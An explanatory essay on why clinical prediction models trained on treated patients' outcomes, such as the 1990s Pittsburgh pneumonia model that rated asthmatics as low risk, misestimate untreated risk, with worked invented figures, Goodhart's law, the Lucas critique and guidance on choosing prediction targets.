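# Learning risk from treated patients: how models trained on observed outcomes misjudge what treatment does

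## What a model learns from patients who were treated

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, temperature and medical history, and returns the chance of an outcome such as death, a stroke or a second hospital stay. Researchers build these models from the records of past patients. From each record they take the facts available early on and the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, such as death within 30 days. Training then adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Hospitals want these models because beds, drugs and attention are limited, and it seems sensible to give them to the patients at highest risk.

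The past patients were treated, though, so their labels record how they fared with the care they got. Where that care worked, the records contain few deaths even from a dangerous condition, and a model trained on them can rate the condition as safe. If a hospital then withholds care because of the rating, patients who were predicted to survive can die. The standard example comes from a 1990s study of pneumonia. Published results support part of that account, and the rest is what the researchers believed had happened.

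### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, doctors at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon set out to make pneumonia cheaper to treat. They wanted to identify patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital) whom doctors could safely treat at home, as described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) puts the 1994 cost of a case in the United States at $7,517 in hospital and at most $421 outside it.

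*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) gives the fullest account of the first round of work. The team had records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. They used 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results, chest X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The label was death in hospital within 60 days, which occurred in about 11% of patients. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

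One of the eight methods produced plain if-then rules. A typical one, from Ambrosino and colleagues, classes patients as low risk if they are under 23 and have a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the method also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. This looks backwards, since asthma is a disease of the airways and pneumonia an infection of the lungs. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other pneumonia patients. A model that followed the rule would have recommended sending asthmatics with pneumonia home.

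The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, which is made of many simple numerical units and is very hard for a person to interpret. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset it reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard statistical method, which adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. AUC is the chance that a patient with the outcome got a higher score than a patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The team had a clinical trial in mind, and the network was the obvious candidate. They decided against using it because they reasoned that if the rule program had learned the asthma pattern, the network had certainly learned it too.

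The researchers could have corrected the network's error about asthma, but they could not inspect the network to find other groups it had wrongly marked as safe. Their hypothetical example was pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known. So the researchers went forward only with models that a person could inspect, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but that error was in a single visible weight that someone could change by hand.

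### What stands on paper, and what the researchers inferred

Ambrosino and colleagues point out that a model cannot learn from inpatient records alone which patients would be safe at home, so they call their two predicted groups "low risk" and "high risk" instead of naming them after the place of treatment.

Neither of the 1990s reports includes the asthma rule, but the pattern is well supported. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used a new kind of readable model on data from the same 14,199 patients and again found that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

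The accuracy figures match results that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005 (0.863 for the network and 0.774 for logistic regression), which came from a second, smaller group of 2,287 patients and used a broader label. That label covered death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for emergencies such as respiratory failure. On the 14,199 inpatients, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02. The wider gap in the smaller group may be partly accidental, because logistic regression's score fell from 0.828 with 1,200 training cases to 0.774 with the full 1,601. Cooper and colleagues thought the drop might come from how they had selected its variables.

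The intensive-care explanation has much less evidence behind it. Caruana and colleagues state it as fact but don't report how many asthmatics, or how many other patients, went to intensive care. None of the 46 variables records a treatment, so no model trained on them could have revealed it. Two years later, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) was more tentative. The team took the rule to the project's doctors, who said the pattern was probably real and that hospitals had probably admitted asthmatics at once, possibly even to intensive care. The doctors added that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

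That last point is a different mechanism, because a patient who arrives early in the illness has a better chance on any ward. Admission decisions may also have contributed. The data cover only inpatients, so if doctors admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia than other patients, the asthmatics in the database were less ill to begin with. The database also didn't distinguish charts that ruled asthma out from charts that never mentioned it, so the comparison group may contain some asthmatics. The doctors knew the wards and their account is plausible, but it is expert opinion about why the asthmatics' risk came out low. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the effect was due to intensive care.

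The doctors believed, on good clinical grounds, that asthmatics would have been at much higher risk outside hospital. The 14,199 records cannot confirm this either, since every patient was in hospital.

### The outcome that nobody records

Statisticians state this problem precisely using *potential outcomes*. For a given treatment, such as intensive care, each patient has two potential outcomes. Y1 is what happens with the treatment, and Y0 is what happens without it. Both are defined whether or not the patient is treated. When the outcome is death, each is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient lives.

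Two patients can both get intensive care and survive even though only one of them needed it. The first would have lived anyway (Y0 = 0, Y1 = 0), while the second would have died without it (Y0 = 1, Y1 = 0). A doctor deciding on admission would like to know this difference, but both records show only a survivor. The label is Y1 for anyone who got the treatment and Y0 for anyone who did not, and the other value is never recorded.

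Which of the two gets recorded depends on the *treatment policy*, the rule or habit that governs whether patients with given features get the treatment. A policy can be a written guideline, but more often it is what doctors at those hospitals tended to do in those years. A model trained on the labels without accounting for treatment therefore estimates *risk under current care*, the chance of the outcome given the patient's features and the policy in force when the data were collected. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home instead needs the *untreated risk*, the chance that Y0 = 1.

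In 1997, Cooper and colleagues in Pittsburgh explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They needed this assumption because the treatment here is hospital admission itself, and every patient in their database had been admitted, so it contained outcomes with treatment (Y1) but none without it (Y0). They noted that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because some very sick people would be sent home.

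By 2005 they also had data on outpatients, and the gap was smaller but still there. Of 686 test patients, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394. Five of those 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with 5 of the 280 patients (1.8%) whom doctors had treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues say in a footnote that how these patients would have done at home is unknown, and the 1.3% applies to home treatment only if they would have done just as well there. That assumption is plausible. The same paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving clinicians a mortality prediction reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. But such an assumption can hold for most low-risk patients and fail badly for the few whose risk is low because of hospital treatment, and an average over all patients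 will hardly show that failure.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, write that the 1997 assumption turned out to be false, with the asthmatics as their evidence. As a matter of medicine they are very probably right. Their evidence is still the doctors' explanation, though, because the asthmatics' outcomes at home are the missing half of the data.

### Confounding by indication

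Comparing patients who got the treatment with patients who did not can still give a distorted estimate of its effect, because doctors' reasons for treating people are usually connected with how ill those people are. The distortion that arises when the reasons for treating a patient also affect the outcome is called *confounding by indication*.

van Geloven and colleagues give a clear case from New Zealand, where researchers used the primary-care records of more than 400,000 people to predict cardiovascular disease over five years. Their model, called PREDICT, had a field for whether the patient took medication to lower blood pressure. For one woman, a smoker with a systolic pressure of 120, the model gives a risk of 11% with the field set to yes and 8% with it set to no. Nobody should conclude that she would be safer without her pills. The likely reason for the difference is that doctors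 prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease and which the model did not include. People on the medication were in more danger before they took the first one.

A useful treatment looks harmful in the New Zealand data, while in the pneumonia data, if the doctors' account is right, a harmful condition looks protective. These opposite errors both arise because doctors direct treatment to the people who seem to need it. If the pneumonia hospitals had picked patients for intensive care by lottery, asthmatics would have received no more of it than anyone else, and it could not have lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

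### Taking the observed risk apart

Take all the patients in a database who share certain features, *x*. Say there are *n* of them. Doctors treated *n*₁, of whom *d*₁ died, and left *n*₀ untreated, of whom *d*₀ died. The observed risk at *x* is the total number of deaths over the total number of patients, (*d*₁ + *d*₀) / *n*. Splitting the fraction in two, and multiplying and dividing each part by the size of its own group, gives

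(*n*₁ / *n*) × (*d*₁ / *n*₁) + (*n*₀ / *n*) × (*d*₀ / *n*₀).

In words:

**observed risk at *x* = share treated × risk among the treated + share untreated × risk among the untreated**

This decomposition holds in any dataset. The risk among the treated is the risk that Y1 = 1, and the risk among the untreated is the risk that Y0 = 1. Observed risk is a weighted average of the two, and the treatment policy determines the weights. When doctors treat nearly everyone with some condition, the observed risk for that condition almost entirely reflects how people do *with* the treatment.

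The untreated risk at *x* splits up the same way, except that Y0 appears in both places:

**untreated risk at *x* = share treated × the risk the treated would have had without treatment + share untreated × risk among the untreated**

Subtract the first line from the second. The parts about untreated patients cancel, leaving

**untreated risk − observed risk = share treated × the amount by which treatment lowered risk among the treated**

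The right-hand side is the number of deaths that treatment prevented, as a fraction of all patients with those features. The observed risk is lower than the untreated risk by exactly this amount. If doctors don't treat a condition, or the treatment doesn't work, the difference is zero and a model trained on labels gives the right answer to both questions. The difference is largest where doctors treat most of the patients and the treatment saves many of them.

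### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They describe 2,000 pneumonia patients, half of whom have asthma. The treatment is intensive care, and the label is death. Severity means how bad the pneumonia was on arrival.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, severe | 540 | 27 (5%) | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| Asthma, mild | 300 | 6 (2%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
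| No asthma, severe | 100 | 5 (5%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| No asthma, mild | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 760 | 57 (7.5%) |

The table is constructed so that, within each row, treatment was given as if at random. Before doctors chose whom to treat, any two asthmatics with severe pneumonia had the same chance of dying, so the outcomes of the 60 who did not get intensive care show what would have happened to the 540 who did, had they gone without it. Real doctors rarely choose patients this way.

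Among patients with asthma, doctors sent 90% of the severe cases and 75% of the mild ones to intensive care. Among patients without asthma, they sent 50% of the severe cases and only 5% of the mild ones.

Suppose someone trains a model on the labels with asthma as the only feature. Among the 1,000 asthmatics there were 27 + 21 + 6 + 10 = 64 deaths, an observed risk of 6.4%. Among the 1,000 others there were 5 + 30 + 1 + 57 = 93 deaths, or 9.3%. The model will predict that asthmatics have about a third lower risk of death, which is correct for these data under this policy.

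To get the untreated risk, we apply each row's untreated death rate to everybody in the row. Without intensive care, 35% of the 600 severe asthmatics and 10% of the 400 mild ones would have died. That is 210 plus 40 deaths, or 250 in 1,000 (25%). Among patients without asthma, 30% of the 200 severe patients and 7.5% of the 800 mild ones would have died. That is 60 plus 60 deaths, or 120 in 1,000 (12%).

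| | Observed deaths per 1,000 | Deaths prevented by intensive care | Deaths per 1,000 if nobody were treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 64 (6.4%) | 186 | 250 (25%) |
| No asthma | 93 (9.3%) | 27 | 120 (12%) |

The middle column is the shortfall from the subtraction above. Intensive care prevented 186 deaths among the asthmatics and 27 among the rest, which is enough to reverse their ranking. Without intensive care, asthmatics are about twice as likely as the others to die, but the model ranks them as the safer group. An insurer setting money aside for next year's patients could use the 6.4% as it stands, provided that care stayed the same. A doctor with one free intensive care bed who read the 6.4% as a measure of need would give the bed to the wrong patient. If the hospital trusted the model enough to stop sending asthmatics to intensive care, it would expect 64 deaths per 1,000 asthmatics,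 but there would be 250.

Looking only at untreated patients gives an estimate below the true 25%. Of the 160 asthmatics who missed intensive care, 31 died, or 19.4%, because doctors had already sent most of the severe cases to intensive care. Of those 160, 100 had mild pneumonia, compared with 400 of the full 1,000. This is confounding by indication again, and it also makes intensive care look less useful than it is. Across all 2,000 patients, 4.0% of the treated died and 11.6% of the untreated, an apparent benefit of 7.6 percentage points. If everyone had gone to intensive care, 3.4% would have died, and if no one had, 18.5% would have, so the real benefit is 15.1 points, about twice as large. Recovering the 25% required both the severity column and the stipulation about chance. A real database may not record severity, and it will almost never come with such a stipulation.

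Suppose, finally, that the same 2,000 people had fallen ill in a town where the hospital sent half the patients in every row to intensive care. The disease and the treatment are the same. Observed risk would then be midway between the risks with and without treatment: 14.4% for the asthmatics (midway between 3.8% and 25%) and 7.5% for the others (between 3% and 12%). A model trained in that town would identify asthma as a serious risk factor.

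## Why higher accuracy does not remove the error

Training a more flexible model on data from more patients, with more recorded about each of them, reduces some errors but leaves the asthma error in place. Training fits the model to what happened under current care, and a better model fits those outcomes more closely.

### Where training leads

Take a model that outputs a risk *f(x)* for patients with features *x*, and score it by the squared difference between *f(x)* and the label, which is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival. Call the risk under current care *p(x)*. Over a very large number of patients with those features, the average squared error is

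*p(x)* × (1 − *p(x)*) + (*f(x)* − *p(x)*)²

The first term comes from chance. Patients with identical features don't all live or all die, so no prediction based on those features can reduce this term. The second term is the model's own error, and it reaches zero only when *f(x)* equals *p(x)*. Log loss, the other common score, is also lowest there. A small dataset or a rigid formula leaves a gap between *f(x)* and *p(x)*. More patients, and a model flexible enough to fit the data, shrink that gap towards zero.

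None of this involves the untreated risk, and its distance from *p(x)* doesn't depend on the size of the database or the model. The invented asthmatics have an observed risk of 6.4% and an untreated risk of 25%. Chance would typically move an estimate of the observed risk by about 2.4 percentage points with records from 100 asthmatics, and by less than 0.1 with records from 100,000. A hospital with the larger database would be more confident in its estimate, but that estimate would still be about 18.6 points below the untreated risk.

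For some patients, the main problem is too little data. Doctors rarely sent the invented patients with mild pneumonia and no asthma to intensive care, so their observed risk of 7.25% is close to their untreated risk of 7.5%. In a sample of 800, chance moves the estimate by about 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.25-point gap between the two risks.

Recording more about each patient helps a model fit the labels better, but part of what it learns is the doctors' admission habits in finer detail. Suppose the model is given severity as well as asthma. It now predicts a risk of 8.0% for severe asthmatics and 17.5% for severe patients without asthma. Without intensive care those risks would be 35% and 30%, and with it both would be 5%. The predictions reverse the order of the untreated risks because doctors gave intensive care to 90% of the first group and 50% of the second.

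van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, reach the same conclusion about cancer models. Neither larger datasets nor more flexible algorithms, they argue, close the gap between accuracy and value for treatment decisions.

### Picking the most accurate model

Developers usually train several models and keep the one that is most accurate on past records. In the invented hospital, that procedure would reject the best model. If the hospital has the same 980 intensive care places as before and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted risk, each model would produce the following results.

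| Who gets the 980 places | AUC on past records | Deaths among the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first, model using asthma only | 0.55 | 282 |
| Highest risk first, model using asthma and severity | 0.61 | 131 |
| Highest risk first, model giving the exact untreated risk | 0.53 | 126 |
| The doctors' own choices | none | 157 |

The model that predicts untreated risk exactly leads to the fewest deaths but has the lowest AUC. Many of the people it ranks highest survived because doctors treated them, so they look like false alarms in the records, which lowers its AUC.

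Higher accuracy can still save lives. Adding severity to the asthma-only model cuts deaths from 282 to 131, close to the lowest number achievable with 980 places, because severity strongly affects the risk of death without intensive care. But this benefit depends on the hospital using the model only to rank patients for a fixed number of places. If the hospital used the same model, with the same AUC of 0.61, to decide who could safely go without intensive care, all 600 severe asthmatics would fall below a 10% risk cut-off. The model would predict 48 deaths among them, but 210 would occur.

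Institutions reinforce the habit of choosing models by accuracy. The American Joint Committee on Cancer publishes a checklist for endorsing risk models, and van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a model can ignore treatment entirely and still satisfy it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) find the same pattern in courts, schools and social services as well as hospitals. Most of the systems they describe use models that developers benchmarked for accuracy, and nobody has to show that outcomes improved.

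### Goodhart's law

One name for this kind of failure is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation through the money supply. Each country tended to target the measure of money whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a post on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside and based it on only limited observations.

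*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites some later support from a 1985 comparison of developed economies, in which the measure of money each country targeted behaved differently from the measures it did not target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that people had grouped under that name. In their set-up, a regulator has a goal they can't observe directly, so they act on a measurable proxy for it.

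In the *regressional* variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also tends to pick high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone. Similarly, a model that wins a contest on AUC was probably also a little lucky in its test patients. In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches extreme values where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind is so strong that a gauge starts to read too low.

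The *causal* variant arises when the regulator's own action changes the relationship. For example, someone measures wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even if the regulator was right about the original situation. In the *adversarial* variant, other people pursuing their own goals cause the problem. The usual example, which may be legend, is that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

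The pneumonia case is in the same category as the windmill example. Accuracy on past records is a proxy for usefulness in deciding treatment. A model can be entirely correct about patients under the care that produced the records, but its predictions may no longer hold once the hospital changes that care. If the Pittsburgh doctors were right, asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival. A hospital that sends asthmatics home removes the intensive care. This loosely matches the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call "intermediary intervention", in which the regulator sets a variable on the causal path between goal and metric. The match is loose because the path here runs from a feature of the patient to the outcome.

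### The Lucas critique

A year after Goodhart's remark, Robert Lucas made a similar argument with much more theory behind it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Economists had fitted large systems of equations to past data and used them both to forecast the next few quarters and to simulate the effects of changes in government policy. Lucas argued that accurate forecasts were no evidence that the simulations were reliable, although the standard theory implied that they were. The numbers in the equations summarise how people decide to spend, invest and set wages. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect policy to be, so the numbers change when the policy does. His main target was the claim, implied by the forecasting models of the day, that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

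Lucas made clear that his objection concerned the difference between the economy's true structure before and after a policy change, not poor estimation of the models. The large-sample argument about hospital records is similar, since even perfect knowledge of risk under the old policy isn't knowledge of risk under a new one. Lucas also noted that forecasters kept their equations accurate by adjusting them after a run of errors in one direction. He accepted that this produced good forecasts, but it gave no information about what an untried policy would do.

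The medical problem is in one way milder than the one Lucas described in economics, where people change their behaviour when policy changes. A new admissions rule doesn't change an asthmatic patient's lungs. If intensive care works equally well however many patients are in it, the risks with and without it stay the same when a hospital changes whom it treats, and only the proportions of treated and untreated patients change. Anyone who knew the two risks separately could calculate the result of any policy, but a model trained on labels alone estimates only their average, weighted by those proportions.

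### Does the label fit?

"Goodhart's law" is arguably the wrong name for this error, since nobody gamed anything. Goodhart's own work supports this objection. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), the training data are honest, but later people know the formula and alter their own inputs, at some cost, to raise their scores. In the simplest version, the cost grows with the square of the alteration, so each person shifts each input in proportion to its weight in the formula. This raises everyone's prediction by the same amount, which a statistician who knows the costs can subtract. The asthma model's error can't be corrected this way, because it varies between groups of patients and depends on a treatment effect that the model never estimated.

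The problem differs from ordinary confounding. If the hospital in the invented town chose by lottery which half of every row to treat, there would be no confounding by indication, but the model would still put asthmatics' risk at 14.4% when their untreated risk is 25%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues draw a related distinction. The usual warning that correlation isn't causation concerns variables that are all in the historical data. A new model's output is not in that data, and comes later as a change in how doctors assign treatment.

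The hospital changes the data by acting on the model, so the error becomes dangerous once someone finds the model useful. "A shift in the data" is a more accurate description, but it leaves out this cause and would apply equally to a new strain of bacteria, which would change the data whether or not anyone had built a model. Liu and colleagues start from the hospital's use of the model, and treat introducing a predictive model as itself a change of policy.

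Goodhart's law, as worded in 1975, also applies without gaming. It requires only a regularity and someone who relies on it for control. Asthmatics' tendency to survive pneumonia is a regularity, and sending asthmatics with pneumonia home because of it is a form of control, so the law applies here.

The idea of a Goodhart effect fits the choice among models less well. Manheim and Garrabrant define the effect as a collapse in the relationship between proxy and goal, caused by optimisation. In the table of intensive care places, AUC was a poor proxy from the start, so there was little relationship to collapse. The model with the exact untreated risks had the lowest AUC before anyone acted on any prediction. Some models also stay accurate after deployment while causing patients to get worse care, so a model can do harm without a collapse in accuracy.

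The term "causal Goodhart" has no settled meaning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of programs that score language models' answers, uses it for a correlation that comes from a common cause. Informative answers tend to be long, so the scoring program learns to favour length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. This is much closer to ordinary confounding than to the windmill example, and Manheim and Garrabrant would class an overlooked common cause as regressional or extremal Goodhart.

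The law is most useful as a warning to hospitals to expect trouble when they start to act on a pattern. The split into a treated share and two separate risks is more useful for working out what to estimate instead.

### Models trained on whole health records

Some newer models learn from the whole health record instead of one label. The record is a sequence of coded events such as diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, admissions and death. Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the event that came next, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. A user can then start from one patient's history and simulate a future by sampling one event after another. If the sequence includes treatments, the user can also add or remove a treatment and compare the simulated futures, so the argument might seem not to apply to these models.

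A perfect model of this kind, sampling both treatments and outcomes, reproduces current care. For severe asthmatics in the invented hospital, it would sample intensive care 90% of the time, and 5% of those patients would die. It would sample no intensive care the other 10% of the time, and 35% of those patients would die. The overall risk of death is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8.0%, the same as the observed figure.

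If the user forces the simulation to omit intensive care, it gives the correct answer, 35%. Treating intensive care as a separate event is therefore a real improvement. But the answer is correct only because the table assumes that doctors assigned intensive care at random within each row. If the records leave out severity, the same simulation gives asthmatics a risk of 19.4% without intensive care and 3.9% with it. The apparent benefit is about 15 points, while the true benefit is about 21.

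Scale could help because longer and richer records may contain severity, or good proxies for it, and a larger model can use them. But accuracy at predicting the next event doesn't show whether the records contain enough of this information. A model can predict both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes very well and still attribute to the treatment a difference in outcomes that severity caused. Weisenthal (2025) notes in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that no one can verify from data alone that a study has measured every confounder.

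Developers could check a model against a randomised trial by simulating both arms for patients who meet the trial's entry criteria, then comparing the simulated difference in outcomes with the real one. Agreement would be good evidence that the model is right about that treatment in that kind of patient, but weaker evidence that it is right about treatments that doctors choose for other reasons.

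### Imitating clinicians

Language models that learn from doctors' notes and decisions raise a further difficulty, which Weisenthal explains by comparing two problems. The *treatment problem* is to find the policy that, if doctors followed it, would give patients the best expected outcome, by each patient's own valuation of benefits and side effects. The imitation problem is to find the policy closest to what clinicians already do, regardless of patients' outcomes. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a language model on text.

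Weisenthal describes a hypothetical medical community that prescribes statins, which lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A perfect imitator would do the same, regardless of the patients' heart outcomes. In the invented hospital, a perfect imitator of the doctors would assign the 980 places as they did, and 157 patients would die. More records of the same doctors would make the imitation more exact, but expected deaths would remain at 157, although assigning the same number of places differently could have reduced them to 126.

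A program that copies clinicians is still useful where they have followed good evidence. The doctors' decisions also resulted in far fewer deaths than the asthma-only model (157 versus 282). Weisenthal accepts that departing from standard practice can cause problems. He describes a compromise that maximises the patient's expected benefit minus a penalty for deviating from what clinicians do, though it's hard to know how large the penalty should be.

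Chatbots already have a training process of roughly this form. After learning to imitate text, they go through reinforcement learning, which adjusts them towards answers that score well. But those scores don't measure patients' outcomes, and Weisenthal argues that a system can solve the problem of chat without solving the problem of treatment. Developers who wanted to train a chatbot on patients' outcomes would face two difficulties familiar to medical researchers. Ethics limits the experiments they can run on patients, and learning from past records requires assumptions they can't confirm from the records.

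## Deciding which risk the model should predict

A patient's risk of death depends on the care they go on to receive, so a prediction means little until its developer says which care it assumes. According to *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020), that assumption is unclear for many of the models available through websites and apps.

### Four targets

Each probability in the table is a proportion of the patients who share the features *x*. *Y* is a patient's recorded outcome, which is 1 if the patient died. *Yg* is the outcome the patient would have under a stated plan *g*. Here, *g* is to give intensive care to every patient with severe pneumonia and to nobody else. The last two columns give the values for the invented hospital.

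| Target | Formula | Suited to | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | P(*Y* = 1) | Budgets, staffing, telling patients what usually happens | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Untreated risk | P(*Y0* = 1) | Judging whether a patient can safely go without treatment | 25% | 12% |
| Risk under a stated plan | P(*Yg* = 1) | Comparing admission rules, or treatment now with treatment later | 7.0% | 7.0% |
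| Difference treatment makes | P(*Y0* = 1) − P(*Y1* = 1) | Giving a scarce treatment where it prevents the most deaths | 21.2 points | 9.0 points |

All three comparisons are correct, even though the first two rows rank the groups in opposite orders and the groups' risks are exactly equal under the stated plan.

The risk under a stated treatment plan, *g*, is the most general target. If *g* is "treat whomever the doctors treated", this is the risk under current care, and if *g* is "treat nobody", it is the untreated risk. The difference between two risks is the hardest target to estimate because it requires two predictions for the same patient, and the errors in both carry over. Liu and colleagues find that, in practice, institutions more often use models that predict the recorded outcome without accounting for the decisions that influenced it.

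### When a forecast is enough

Caruana's lecture slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, label the original pneumonia model "Correct for Actuarial Use". He considers it good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. Conversely, an insurer that budgeted for the invented asthmatics from their untreated risk would overestimate deaths by a factor of almost four.

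Kleinberg and colleagues made a more general argument in 2015, which Liu and colleagues retell. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella doesn't change the weather and everyone already knows what it does in the rain. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how much the drug would change the outcome. Anyone can look back at past weather and work out how carrying or not carrying an umbrella would have turned out, but a patient's record shows the result of only one choice.

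Some hospital decisions affect the outcome being predicted, and others don't. A manager can plan next week's nursing roster from a forecast of pneumonia cases, because the number of nurses on duty has no effect on how many people catch pneumonia. But sending a patient to intensive care affects whether that patient lives.

Prediction can also be enough for choosing whom to help, if the help works so well that differences in how people respond hardly matter. Liu and colleagues describe a Los Angeles programme that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them cash. If the money nearly always prevents homelessness, the programme only has to find the people who would lose their homes without it, which means predicting untreated risk. If the programme later retrained its model on people it had already helped, those people would appear to be at low risk.

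A high risk under current care can also mislead by suggesting that the patient needs more aggressive treatment. As van Geloven and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper, the model doesn't predict the patient's risk under that treatment. The patient may score high because the available treatments don't work for people like them.

### When treatment starts after the prediction

Intensive care for pneumonia usually starts soon after admission, so a model can handle it as a single choice. Other treatments start months or years after the prediction. A patient assessed for heart risk today might start a statin in four years, and nobody can enter that into the model now. In 2020, van Geloven and colleagues set out four ways to define the risk in this situation, adapted from a European guideline on clinical trials.

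The example is death among Dutch patients with kidney failure who had just started dialysis. The later treatment is a transplant, which 749 of the 2,045 patients received. The only predictors were age and type of dialysis, so the figures illustrate the definitions and are not a guide for real patients. In the formulas, *T* is the time to death, *V* is the time to transplant, *h* is ten years, and *T∞* is the time to death if the patient never got a transplant.

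| What the model does with a later transplant | Formula | Question it answers | Age 50 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | P(*T* ≤ *h*) | How likely is death within ten years, with the usual access to transplants? | 43% | 87% |
| Counts it as part of the outcome | P(min(*T*, *V*) ≤ *h*) | How likely is either death or a transplant? | 95% | 95% |
| Follows patients only until it happens | P(*T* ≤ *h* and *T* < *V*) | How likely is death before any transplant? | 34% | 78% |
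| Supposes it never happens | P(*T∞* ≤ *h*) | How likely would death be if transplants did not exist? | 59–62% | 92–94% |

Ignoring the transplant gives the risk under current care, but it requires knowing what happened to patients after the transplant. The dialysis study had stopped following people at that point, so the researchers had to find the later deaths in a national registry.

Counting a transplant as part of the outcome can make sense, even though it puts a success in the same category as a death. Subtracting the result from 100% gives the chance of being alive and still without a transplant after ten years, which is 5% at both ages. Over those ten years, most of the 50-year-olds get a transplant, while most of the 70-year-olds die without one. A combined outcome also makes sense when treatment is a sign that the event was about to happen, as when doctors reopen a heart artery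 that would otherwise have caused a heart attack.

For waiting lists, such as the one for liver transplants, it makes sense to follow patients only until they are treated. A low predicted risk can then mean that patients are fairly healthy or that they get organs quickly.

Only the risk without any transplant can inform the decision to give one. It is the untreated risk, extended over time. At age 50 it is 16 to 19 points above the risk under current care. At 70 the gap is only 5 to 7 points, because fewer patients of that age get a transplant. The other three figures hold only while access to transplants stays the same. If hospitals began giving transplants sooner to one group of patients, for example, the predicted risk of dying before a transplant would be too high for that group.

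Estimating the untreated risk requires assumptions about why some patients got transplants and others didn't, and nobody can test these assumptions on the data. The estimates of 59% to 62% came from four methods, all of which would be wrong if doctors had chosen patients for reasons that the study didn't record. Some statisticians therefore argue against hypothetical risks and would rather "stick to this world". Van Geloven and colleagues reply that the intended use should determine which risk the model predicts, and that researchers who doubt their assumptions can check how much the predictions change when the assumptions fail.

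Developers rarely make this choice openly. Among 16 published models of death on dialysis, five stopped following patients at transplant, which implicitly targets the risk without a transplant, and the developers did not explain what this meant for the predictions. Three models included deaths after transplant. Three excluded everyone who later received a transplant, and so selected patients by a future event. For the other five, the developers did not report how they handled transplants.

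A model meant to guide statin prescribing should predict the risk without statins, but it can count other drugs as part of current care if doctors' use of them is stable.

### QRISK3 and later statins

QRISK3 estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease, including heart attacks and strokes, within ten years. Doctors in the UK use it to decide whom to offer statins. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, derived it from the 1998 to 2015 records of 7.89 million people at English general practices. The model ranked another 2.67 million people by risk very well, with a C statistic (a measure similar to AUC, for data where follow-up varies) of 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men.

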